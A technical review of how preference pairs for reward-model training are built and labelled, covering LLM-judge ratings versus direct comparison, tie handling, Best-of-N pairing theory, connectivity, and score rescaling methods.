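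*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how well AI ratings can rank answers to the same prompt. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four responses to each from Llama models. GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these ratings with reference scores that came with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses, but only 0.27 within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores.

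The two correlations differ because most of the variation (74% for GPT-5's ratings and 81% for the reference scores) was between prompts. Some prompts received better answers than others, and GPT-5 was fairly good at detecting this. Preference pairs keep only the differences between answers to the same prompt, which GPT-5 judged much less well.

GPT-5 used only about 20 values on its 0–100 scale, and 66.5% of comparisons within a prompt were ties. When neither the ratings nor the reference scores were tied, both ranked the same response higher 67.6% of the time. A developer who converted these ratings into preference pairs would lose two thirds of the possible pairs to ties, and about a third of the rest would mark the response with the lower reference score as preferred.

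Landesberg also measured *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves. Suppose four responses have quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74 and a perfect pick gets 0.90, so a recovery of 21% would mean an average of about 0.78. Choosing responses by GPT-5's ratings gave a recovery of 21.0% and selected the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

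Direct comparison did much better than separate ratings when Landesberg tested GPT-5 both ways on 7,000 pairs. In the direct comparison, GPT-5 saw both responses and could choose A, B or a tie. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In the pairs where the ratings tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison nearly always produced a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. The recovery figures are somewhat too high because 500 of the pairs set a normal response against a deliberately bad one.

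Landesberg concludes that coarse scores are not the whole cause. Forcing the ratings onto a 20-point scale left recovery unchanged at 20.7%, but this is weak evidence because GPT-5 was already using only about 20 values. The errors among pairs that did not tie are better evidence, since coarse scores cannot explain most of them. In a stricter test, which compared every pair among four responses and counted the tokens used, direct comparison did worse than ratings, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

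The choice of judge matters as well. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, five judges that rated responses separately gave these results:

| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

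GPT-5.2's separate ratings recovered more than GPT-5's direct comparisons did, although the two tests used different sets of responses. Correlation across all responses overstated every judge's performance, so a developer who plans to build pairs from ratings should check the correlation within each prompt.

### What filtering removes

Developers often filter comparisons before training. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators graded most pairs on a scale of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, with negative numbers favouring the first response. Wang and colleagues took the three most similar grades for each pair and rounded their mean to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs in which those grades spanned more than two points, such as −1, 2 and 3. They also dropped the 22% whose mean rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1. This left 7,118 pairs.

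Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw grades to 0.843 after they removed outlying grades and widely split pairs, and to 0.878 after they removed the zeros.

Much of this rise follows from the procedure itself. If three grades disagree about which response is better, they either span more than two points or consist only of −1s and 1s, in which case the mean rounds to zero. The two filters therefore keep only pairs in which the three grades agree on the winner. The annotators still disagreed on some of those pairs. If five people gave the grades −2, −2, 2, 2 and 2, the procedure would keep the three 2s and record a clear preference, although two of the five preferred the other response. Under Zhang and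 Su's rule, the same pair would count as a disagreement.

The filters remove careless answers, but also pairs that are genuinely close and pairs on which people want different things. A scorer trained on the remaining pairs gets no direct evidence that some differences are small or disputed. The validation set went through the same filters, so accuracy on it does not show how the scorer handles close or disputed pairs. Meta filtered its data for Llama 3 in a similar way. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's annotators chose among four grades of preference, but training merged the two strongest and discarded the other two.

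### What to do with ties

Ties are informative because they occur mostly between responses or models of similar quality. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) studied pairs of chatbots that people had compared at least 200 times on Chatbot Arena. The median share of ties was 11.4% across all pairs, but 21.1% for pairs in which neither chatbot won more than 60% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

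The simplest approach is to drop ties. This loses little data if ties are rare, but a generous tie rule can discard many pairs. Zhang and Su had an AI judge score the drama scripts separately, using two different rubrics. When any difference in score counted as a preference, the judge picked the script that people preferred in about 72% of pairs. When differences of up to 0.5 counted as ties, this fell to 35–37%. A developer who dropped those ties would therefore have lost about half of the correct verdicts. The same model was right in 85.1% of pairs when it compared the scripts directly.

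Another approach is to count a tie as half a vote for each side. In training, this means using a target probability z of 0.5 in a more general form of the pairwise loss, where g is the score gap between the first and second response:

loss = −z log σ(g) − (1 − z) log σ(−g)

The derivative with respect to g is σ(g) − z. With z = 1 this is the usual loss, which always pushes the scores apart. With z = 0.5 the derivative is zero when the scores are equal, so a tie pulls the two scores together. At a gap of 2 the derivative is 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38, so a tie pulls the scores together about as strongly as an ordinary pair pushes them apart at a gap of 0.5.

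Lee also calculated how the treatment of ties affects the number of judgements needed to tell which of two chatbots people prefer. The relevant quantity is the margin, the distance between a chatbot's win rate and 50%. For a fairly close comparison (the 10th percentile of margins), the results were:

| Treatment of ties | Margin | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.133 | 186 |
| Count half a vote for each side | 0.105 | 300 |
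| Count them all against one chatbot | 0.093 | 385 |

The required number grows with the inverse square of the margin. Lee's approximate formula, 2.63 divided by the squared margin, gives lower figures (149, 239 and 304), but the ratios between them are nearly the same.

The table exaggerates the advantage of dropping ties. The 186 judgements are only the decided ones, so if 21% of verdicts are ties, a developer has to collect about 235 to get them. The figure of 300 is too high because the formula assumes half-votes vary as much as full votes, and correcting this brings it down to about 235 as well. The two methods therefore need about the same number of judgements to find the better chatbot, but half-votes also show how close the two are.

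A developer can also add ties to the probability model. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a parameter λ of at least 1 controls how common ties are:

P(first wins) = σ(g − log λ)

P(second wins) = σ(−g − log λ)

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With λ = 1 there are no ties, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With λ = 1.5, two equally good responses each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time, near the rate Lee found in close comparisons. If the first response scores 1 higher than the second, it wins 64% of the time, loses 20% and ties 16%.

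Liu and colleagues object that λ needs tuning, that a scorer doesn't need to predict ties, and that finer grades of preference would need more parameters. The tuning objection is fairly weak, because training could fit λ along with the scorer's weights. But the extra parameters are inconvenient when annotators choose from many grades.

Liu and colleagues' alternative, *ordinal feedback*, gives each grade its own target probability in the general loss above. "Slightly better" might become 0.75 and a tie 0.5. This is correct if the targets are right on average. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first response, the targets from many annotators should average 0.8. Annotators may not use the words that way, so Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response.

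Liu and colleagues tested the idea with labels from a large reward model, which supplied a preference probability for every pair. A small Llama scorer trained on plain "better or worse" labels reached 76.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Adding ties raised this to 80.2%, using five grades gave 81.0%, and using the exact probabilities gave 81.9%. A small Gemma scorer also gained most from adding ties. But they generated the labels to be right on average, as the method assumes, so the experiment does not show whether people's grades are right on average too.

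In a second experiment, they varied the share of ties in a training set of fixed size. As the share rose from 0 to 75%, the Llama scorer's accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 75% and 78%. But adding ties improved the predicted probabilities. With no ties, the average loss against the large model's probabilities was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, while a scorer that gave every response the same score would have a loss of only 0.69. The scorers put most pairs in the right order, but the gaps between their scores were far too large. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. Ties therefore seem to help mainly with the size of the gaps. Training on ties alone failed because a scorer can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

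A developer using an AI judge can avoid many ties by scoring each response with the judge's mean rating. When a language model rates a response, it assigns a probability to every possible rating, and developers usually keep only the most likely one. Suppose the judge gives both responses a 7 with probability 0.6, and puts the remaining 0.4 on an 8 for response A and a 6 for response B. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B.

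Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of a judge's rating distribution was more accurate than its most likely rating in 92 of 120 tests. On a nine-point scale, the most likely ratings tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. The mean picked the right response in 72% and 69% of those tied pairs, respectively. Offering more ratings did not reduce ties for GPT-4o, whose most likely ratings tied in 20% of pairs on a 99-point scale.

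Asking the judge to write an explanation first can make the mean rating less useful. GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench had a standard deviation of about 10% of the scale without an explanation and 4% with one, because the rating was largely settled by the time the model finished writing. When judges gave scores, the mean was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 tests. But small models usually did need the explanation when they had to choose the better of two responses.

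When a provider does not reveal these probabilities, the developer can sample several ratings and average them. Repeated ratings vary. Even the most consistent models that Girrbach and colleagues tested gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time.

### A pipeline that checks its pairs

Some developers combine ratings with direct comparison. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built preference pairs from records of AI agents at work, including their messages, tool calls and results. Three AI judges, all different from the models that produced the records, rated each record from 1 to 5, and the median became its score. Cases were reviewed further if the ratings differed by two points or more, the judges disagreed about a serious fault, or two records tied. The team left out cases that remained unclear.

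The developers then paired high-scoring records with lower-scoring ones. They included both hard pairs, with a score gap of 1, and easy pairs, with a gap of 2 or more. They also varied the length of the records so that a scorer could not simply learn to prefer longer ones. A separate AI judge then compared the two records in each pair, and the developers kept only the pairs where it confirmed the original order.

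This last check catches some of the errors that come from rating responses separately, but it requires one extra comparison per pair. It probably also removes more hard pairs than easy ones, since two methods of judging are more likely to disagree when the records are close. The final mix may therefore be easier than the developers intended. The check also cannot catch mistakes that all the judges share, such as a preference for a confident tone.

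Two people independently compared the records in 291 of the finished pairs. They agreed well with each other, with a kappa between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the type of task. This shows that people can largely agree on which record is better, but not how often they agreed with the pipeline's labels. To find the error rate of such a dataset, a developer has to compare the human verdicts with the stored labels.

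## How the choice of pairs changes the learned score

A pairing rule such as "best against worst" changes the target scores for training, even if the responses and the judge stay the same. In an unintended example from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), one scorer learned to distinguish human-written responses from model-written ones. Its scores correlated negatively with the correct labels on a benchmark where models had written both responses.

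### Best-of-N pairs

Many developers build pairs by *Best-of-N* sampling. They draw N responses to a prompt from one source, usually a language model, and a judge picks the best one as the chosen response. There are two common ways to pick the rejected response:

- *Best against random* takes one of the other N − 1 responses at random.
- *Best against worst* takes the response that the judge considers worst.

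With N = 2, both give an ordinary comparison.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out which scores such pairs produce. It assumes that every response has a true quality, that no two responses tie and that the judge is never wrong. It also defines two reference versions that are easier to analyse because the rejected response does not come from the same N responses as the chosen one. The rejected response is a single fresh draw from the source in *best against independent*, and the worst of N fresh draws in *best against independent worst*.

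In both reference versions the chosen and rejected responses are independent, so the best-fitting score is log(p₊/p₋), the log-ratio from the same group's earlier paper. What remains is to find the two distributions. Let F(y) be the share of the source's responses that are no better than y, and F⁻(y) the share that are strictly worse. The difference between them is P_base(y), the probability of drawing y itself. Response y is the best of N if all N draws are no better than y, but not all of them are strictly worse:

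P_best(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

For best against independent, the target is therefore

r(y) = log (P_best(y) / P_base(y))

up to a constant for each prompt. Dividing F^N − (F⁻)^N by F − F⁻ gives

P_best / P_base = F^(N−1) + F^(N−2) F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(N−1)

Every term that depends on y rises with its quality, so the target ranks all responses correctly. A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so F and F⁻ are almost equal and each of the N terms is close to F^(N−1). The target becomes log N + (N − 1) log F, and the gap between responses at quantiles F₁ and F₂ is

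gap = (N − 1) · ln(F₁ / F₂)

Suppose one response is better than 90% of what the model writes and another is better than 50%. With N = 4, the gap between their learned scores is 3 × ln 1.8, or about 1.8, which means odds of about 6 to 1. With N = 16, the same two responses and the same judge give a gap of about 8.8, or odds of about 6,700 to 1.

The same steps for best against independent worst give a target of (N − 1) · ln(F / (1 − F)). The two rules space the responses very differently:

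| Quantiles compared | Against independent, N = 4 | Against independent, N = 16 | Against independent worst, N = 4 | Against independent worst, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 36.0 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 1.8 | 8.8 | 6.6 | 33.0 |
| 0.50 and 0.10 | 4.8 | 24.1 | 6.6 | 33.0 |

Pairing the best response with an independent one compresses the top of the scale and stretches the bottom, so good and excellent responses get similar scores. Pairing it with the worst response from an independent set treats both ends alike. For a given N, the gap between two scores under either rule depends only on the responses' quantiles. If the response at the 90th percentile became ten times better without overtaking any other, its target score would not change. The size of a gap therefore depends on N, the pairing rule and the other responses the source tends to produce.

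### Why the practical versions have no finite optimum

In best against independent, the chosen response is the best of N candidates and the rejected response is a fresh draw. All N + 1 responses are independent draws and equally likely to be the best, so the rejected response is better than the chosen one with probability 1/(N + 1). With N = 4, a fifth of the pairs are in the wrong order. These pairs keep the target finite, because a scorer that makes the gaps too wide has a larger loss on them.

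If the judge is never wrong, the better response wins every comparison in both best against random and best against worst. No finite scores then minimise the loss, because widening the gaps between scores always lowers it. The size of the learned gaps depends on what stops them growing, such as a limit on the scores, the end of training or, if the judge is imperfect, its mistakes.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the practical versions approach the reference versions as N grows, provided that scores stay within a fixed bound and the average of any two allowed scorers is also allowed. Linear heads with bounded weights meet these conditions, but neural networks generally do not. For best against random, the average squared difference between the two sets of gaps is at most c/(N − 1) for some constant c. With many candidates, a fresh draw would seldom beat the winner, so a random leftover is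 almost the same as a fresh draw.

When each pair sets the best response against the worst, the difference is at most c·ρ^N, where ρ is below 1. The proof assumes a finite list of possible responses, from which both versions almost always pick the same best and worst once N is large. If those two responses are rare, as they would be among long texts, ρ is close to 1 and the difference shrinks slowly.

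The guarantees are also loose. For scores between −5 and 5, the constant c in the proof for best against random is above one million, while the squared difference cannot exceed 400. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit at the values of N that developers use.

### The trade-off between gaps and connectivity

Larger gaps make the order of two responses easier to learn. If the target gap is 1.8, the scorer can misjudge it by up to 1.8 and still rank the pair correctly. With N = 16, it can be wrong by up to 8.8. But a larger N also produces fewer pairs in which both responses are poor. Among 100,000 best-against-random pairs, both responses come from the worse half of the model's output in about 25,000 pairs if N = 2, 6,250 if N = 4, and one or two if N = 16. At N = 16, the scorer therefore has almost no direct evidence about how to rank poor responses against one another.

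*Connectivity* measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test pairs. For two scorers f and g, write Δf and Δg for the gaps that they give to a pair. Connectivity is

λ = min over f, g of  E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²]

λ is an infimum over all scorers that the developer allows. It is low if two scorers can agree on nearly all training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs, because the training data then give little basis for choosing between them. In Pukdee and colleagues' earlier paper, λ for a linear head is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. It is near zero if the training pairs hardly vary in some direction of the embedding. If the two responses in each training pair never differ in tone, for example, the data don't determine the weight on tone.

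As N grows, best against independent turns into a star, in which the best response is compared with all the others. Best against independent worst shrinks to a single link between the best response and the worst. A star still connects every response, and the upper bound on connectivity that Pukdee and colleagues prove for best against independent is consistent with this. One term in the bound shrinks exponentially with N but another does not shrink, so the bound does not show that connectivity falls to zero.

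They combine gaps and connectivity in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the trained scorer puts in the right order. For best against independent, with high probability and for any k > 0,

accuracy ≥ Pr(|ln(F₁/F₂)| ≥ k + M/N) − D · C(n) / (N² k² λ)

The probability is the share of test pairs whose quantiles are far enough apart. The subtracted term accounts for estimation error. In that term, C(n) measures how freely the scorers can fit n training pairs and falls as n grows, while D and M are constants. Raising N helps through N² but hurts through λ. When n is large, the subtracted term is already small, so a larger N can reduce it only slightly. The constants are unknown, so a developer cannot calculate the best N from the formula.

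Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are cheap. In a synthetic test with best-against-independent pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy on small datasets. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 was at least as accurate as larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

In their test on real text, Llama 3.1 8B answered prompts from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, and an existing reward model served as the judge. They trained a linear head on frozen embeddings. A larger N again helped when there were few pairs, but N = 2 never overtook it as the number of pairs grew. Pairing the best answer with the worst gave better results than pairing the best with a random one on small datasets, and similar results on large ones.

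With best-against-random pairs, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The N = 2 pairs needed half as many responses (16,384 against 32,768) and may also need fewer comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues suggest finding the best of N with a knockout tournament of about log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds. A tournament of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 pairs would require 30,720. A large N therefore saves labelling effort only where a judge can quickly spot the best of many candidates, as may be possible with images.

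### Changing the source of responses

The developer can also change the gaps by changing which responses the source produces. For the same responses at quantiles 0.9 and 0.5, the gap is about 1.8 when N = 4. If the developer filters out three quarters of the responses that lie between them in quality, their quantiles become 0.86 and 0.71, and the gap falls to about 0.55. Pukdee and colleagues call the share of responses between two others their *between mass*, and advise developers to raise it for the comparisons that matter most.

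They tested the advice on safety, mathematics and general prompts by making responses in one quality band more or less common before forming pairs with N = 4. On the safety data, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy most, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it considerably. This fits the theory if the important comparisons are between harmful answers and mediocre but acceptable ones.

The other results support the theory less clearly. In mathematics, removing medium-scoring responses helped, although the advice was to keep many nearly correct solutions. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the source was already strong, so its medium-scoring responses were as good as the correct answers in the test set. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. On general prompts, adding responses from the middle or upper part of the range lowered accuracy, and the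 score distribution shifted only slightly.

### Four datasets compared

Most developers start from a dataset that somebody else has built, and its gaps and connectivity are then fixed. In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear head on frozen Llama 3.1 8B embeddings with 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all four scorers on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, labelled by a separate reward model:

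| Training data | Average score gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had large gaps but poor connectivity to the test pairs. Both emphasise safety, so their pairs seldom vary in the ways that separate good and bad answers to everyday requests. SHP had the smallest gaps but by far the highest connectivity, and it beat both by more than three points. UltraFeedback had the largest gaps and fairly high connectivity, and it came first.

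Comparing SHP with the two safety datasets gives the best evidence here that connectivity matters, because gaps alone would predict the opposite order. The rest of the table is weaker evidence. UltraFeedback had the advantage of a test set from the same dataset. HH-RLHF had nearly four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but was no more accurate, though their accuracies are too close to tell apart. With only four datasets, differences in topic or label quality could also explain much of the pattern.

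In synthetic experiments in the same paper, Pukdee and colleagues varied connectivity alone by keeping the true scores fixed and making the rejected responses range from very bad to nearly as good as the best. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and choosing rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when the true gaps were already large.

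### How bad the rejected response should be

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested how far apart the chosen and rejected responses should be. They trained policies by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the pairwise loss to the language model itself instead of a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's "score" is how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did, multiplied by a constant. The results may therefore not carry over to separate reward models.

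For each UltraFeedback prompt, a language model wrote 200 responses and an existing reward model scored them. Xiao and colleagues selected seven of these, with the highest score, the lowest score, and the scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, so they built 21 datasets for each of four starting models and trained 84 policies. They measured win rates, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions.

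The usual method pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Policies trained this way generally did not improve as the number of responses rose from 5 to 200, and for some models they got worse. The best policies mostly came from pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean score with one two standard deviations below it. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than the usual method. Pairing two good responses, at two and one standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.6%. The usual method had the lowest training loss but did not produce the best policy, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting.

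For developers who cannot generate 200 responses, they suggest rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random responses as a stand-in for one that scores two standard deviations below the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, however, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The policies still improved, up to a point, when the chosen response came from a larger pool and the rejected one from five. This suggests that the exact position of the rejected response matters less than keeping it away from the extreme.

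Pukdee and colleagues found no disadvantage in using the worst response as the rejected one when training scorers, but they did not test values of N near 200. At that size, pairing the best response with the worst would train the scorer almost entirely on unusually good and unusually bad text.

### Hard pairs and near-identical pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that the two responses' ratings differ by less than one point in about half of UltraFeedback's pairs. They trained policies with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and the policies got worse as the rating differences shrank. One suspected cause is that DPO can make both responses less probable when they are nearly alike.

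Pang and colleagues found that hard pairs still helped when they trained the policy only to imitate the chosen responses. Imitation ignores the rejected response, so this result does not show that the ranking within those pairs was informative. A reward model has no equivalent training step because it does not generate responses.

Other studies of policies suggest that developers can drop many close pairs with little loss in performance. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) raised the minimum rating difference from one to five, which cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The higher threshold also raised the share of chosen responses written by a stronger teacher model, from about 30% to 35–38%. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), selecting pairs with large differences in reasoning quality allowed training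 on a fraction of the data without loss of performance.

For a scorer, the case for close pairs depends on what the scores are for. Fisher information measures how much a comparison narrows down the weights. For a linear head, one comparison contributes

p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

where p is the preference probability and d is the difference between the two embeddings. The factor p(1 − p), which makes large gaps hard to measure, is about 0.12 at a gap of 1.8 and about 0.00015 at 8.8. If the two texts are nearly identical, d is small instead, which is also why Xie and colleagues found weak updates on such pairs. The most informative comparisons are between texts that differ clearly but are about equally good.

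Pairs with a wide gap in quality help a model learn the order of responses, but learning accurate gap sizes also requires close pairs. Liu and colleagues found that adding ties shrinks oversized score gaps, and *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses ties for the same purpose in a reward model for video. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes choosing the ties whose responses a trained model scores furthest apart. If two responses are equally good, a wide score gap probably comes from an irrelevant feature such as length, and training on the tie should weaken the model's reliance on that feature.

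### Pairs from different prompts

A pair can also combine responses to two different prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss works without change, and such pairs provide the missing evidence about how one prompt's scores compare with another's. Sun and colleagues argue that judges should also label these pairs more accurately, provided they make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is wider. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more than responses to the same prompt, because quality varies between prompts as well as within them.

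Their theorem requires the quality of responses to each prompt to follow a symmetric distribution with one peak, and judges' accuracy to rise at a decreasing rate as the difference in quality between two responses grows. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and a judge picks the better of two responses with a probability equal to the logistic function of their difference in quality. The judge then labels 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If differences between prompts account for three quarters of the total variance, close to what Landesberg measured on Chatbot Arena prompts, the overall standard deviation is 2 and accuracy on cross-prompt pairs is 77.8%.

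Sun and colleagues tested this in the same set-up as their comparison with classifiers, where a reward model serves as the judge. Scorers trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than scorers trained on same-prompt pairs. To find out why, they scored ten responses per prompt and built two artificial datasets. In one, each same-prompt pair consisted of the two middle-scoring responses. Scorers trained on these pairs often brought no improvement, and cross-prompt pairs helped greatly. In the other, each pair consisted of the best and worst responses, and cross-prompt pairs made little difference. Randomly drawn same-prompt pairs had average score differences about as small as the middle-scoring pairs did, so ordinary datasets may often have the same problem.

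The simulated judge makes the task easier than it would be for people. It gives every response a number, so it can always compare a recipe with a piece of legal advice, and its errors depend only on the difference between the two numbers. A person might have no consistent answer, or might choose a response because they prefer the question it answers. If the judge was trained on same-prompt pairs, as most reward models are, its training data did not determine how scores for different prompts compare. The experiment shows that cross-prompt labels can improve the ranking within a prompt, but it does not show that people can supply labels of that quality.

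## Why and how scores are rescaled before training

Rescaling ratings doesn't change the preference pairs if a developer uses the ratings only to decide which of two responses won. Suppose a judge rates three responses 9, 7 and 5 on a scale of 1 to 10. Mapping that scale to the range 0 to 1 turns the ratings into 0.89, 0.67 and 0.44, and the three preference pairs stay the same. Any strictly increasing function, such as a square or a logarithm, also preserves the pairs, because it keeps the ratings in the same order.

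Rounding and clipping are not strictly increasing, so they can turn two different ratings into a tie. Rescaling ratings before averaging them can also change which response wins, even if the rescaling is strictly increasing. Suppose two judges give response A a 9 and a 2, and both give response B a 5. A has the higher mean, 5.5 against 5. If the developer takes square roots first, B has the higher mean, 2.24 against 2.21.

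The winner can also change if different judges rated the two responses and the developer rescales each judge's ratings separately. Suppose a lenient judge, whose ratings average 9, gives A an 8, and a strict judge, whose ratings average 5, gives B a 7. A wins on the raw ratings, but B wins by +2 to −1 after the developer subtracts each judge's average.

### Where rescaling matters

Rescaling matters whenever the developer uses the ratings as numbers:

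- Ratings pooled from several scales or judges have no common unit. A 4 is a good mark out of 5 and a poor one out of 10.
- In regression the rating is the target, so a rescaled rating is a new target.
- Some developers turn the difference between two ratings into a soft label, a target probability between 0 and 1. The size of that difference depends on the scale.
- The same goes for a margin term, a constant in the loss that asks for a score gap of at least a certain size, if the developer sets it from the rating difference.
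- A pairing rule such as "gap of at least 2" keeps no pairs at all once the ratings lie between 0 and 1.
- A bounded head is an output layer, such as a sigmoid, that keeps scores inside a fixed interval. A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, so it can never match a rating of 7.

In *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context*, Chakravarty (2025) trained one model on eight sets of school essays, with marks from 2 to 12 in one set, 1 to 6 in another and 0 to 3 in several more. The loss combined squared error with a term that compared pairs of essays within each batch. With raw marks, the set with the widest range would have contributed the largest squared errors, and a poor 4 out of 12 would have outranked a perfect 3 out of 3. Chakravarty standardised the marks within each set before training. *JudgeMoE* (2026) describes a similar step for AI judges, rescaling their scores on datasets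 with different scales to the range 0 to 1 before calculating a combined score.

Rescaling can affect one step of a procedure and not another. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models on responses to 1,000 prompts. It mapped each model's scores to 0–1, using that model's lowest and highest scores in the whole dataset. This could not change which response a model preferred, but it could change the next step, which selected, for every two reward models, the pairs of responses on which their score gaps differed most. If a single outlier doubled one model's range, the rescaled gaps between its other scores would halve, and different pairs might be selected.

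### Six methods on one set of ratings

The table lists the usual methods for rescaling a raw rating x. L and U are the lowest and highest ratings the scale allows, and n is the number of ratings.

| Method | Formula | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max, scale's own limits | (x − L) / (U − L) | Order, relative distances, absolute level | Nothing, if L and U are on record |
| Min–max, observed limits | (x − min) / (max − min) | Order, relative distances | Absolute level and spread |
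| Percentile clipping | Min–max between two percentiles, with ratings beyond them moved to 0 or 1 | Relative distances between the percentiles | Absolute level and spread, and all differences beyond the percentiles |
| Standardising | (x − mean) / standard deviation | Order, relative distances | Absolute level and spread |
| Ranks | (rank − 1) / (n − 1) | Order | All distances |
| Sigmoid | σ((x − m) / s), for a chosen centre m and width s | Order, and roughly the distances near m | Most of the distance between ratings far from m |

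Suppose a judge rates six responses on a scale of 0 to 100 and gives them 20, 70, 72, 72, 76 and 80. The 20 is an outlier. In this example, we clip scores at the 20th and 80th percentiles, which are 70 and 76. With thousands of ratings, a developer would clip much less, for instance at the 1st and 99th percentiles. The sigmoid is centred at the median, 72, and has a width of 4.

| Rating | Scale limits | Observed limits | Clipping | Standardised | Ranks | Sigmoid |
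|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −2.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 70 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 72 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 72 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 76 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

If the lowest and highest observed ratings set the limits, the outlier squeezes the other five ratings into the top sixth of the range. Without it, they would run from 0 to 1. Standardising has the same problem, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. The ratings of 70 and 80 are 0.49 standard deviations apart with the outlier and 2.8 without it.

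Clipping, ranks and the sigmoid keep the other ratings distinct, but they understate how bad the outlier is. Understating it helps if the 20 was a typing error. But if the response recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, clipping gives it the same target as an acceptable answer rated 70. A developer should look at the outliers before choosing a method, and keep the raw ratings, because ranks and clipped values can't be converted back.

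Observed limits also depend on which other scores are in the set. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, uses them to rescale scores within each combination of competition and time budget. The best model always gets 1 and the worst always gets 0, even if their results are almost identical, and adding one very weak model would raise most of the other scores.

Min–max methods and standardising are all linear, so on a single set of ratings they differ only in the zero point and the unit. Changing either does not affect Pearson correlation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *REAL* that the prediction with the smallest expected squared error also has the highest possible Pearson correlation with the ratings. Any version of that prediction multiplied by a positive number and shifted has the same correlation. A developer who tests a regression-trained scorer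 only by Pearson correlation would therefore not notice if its scores were in the wrong unit.

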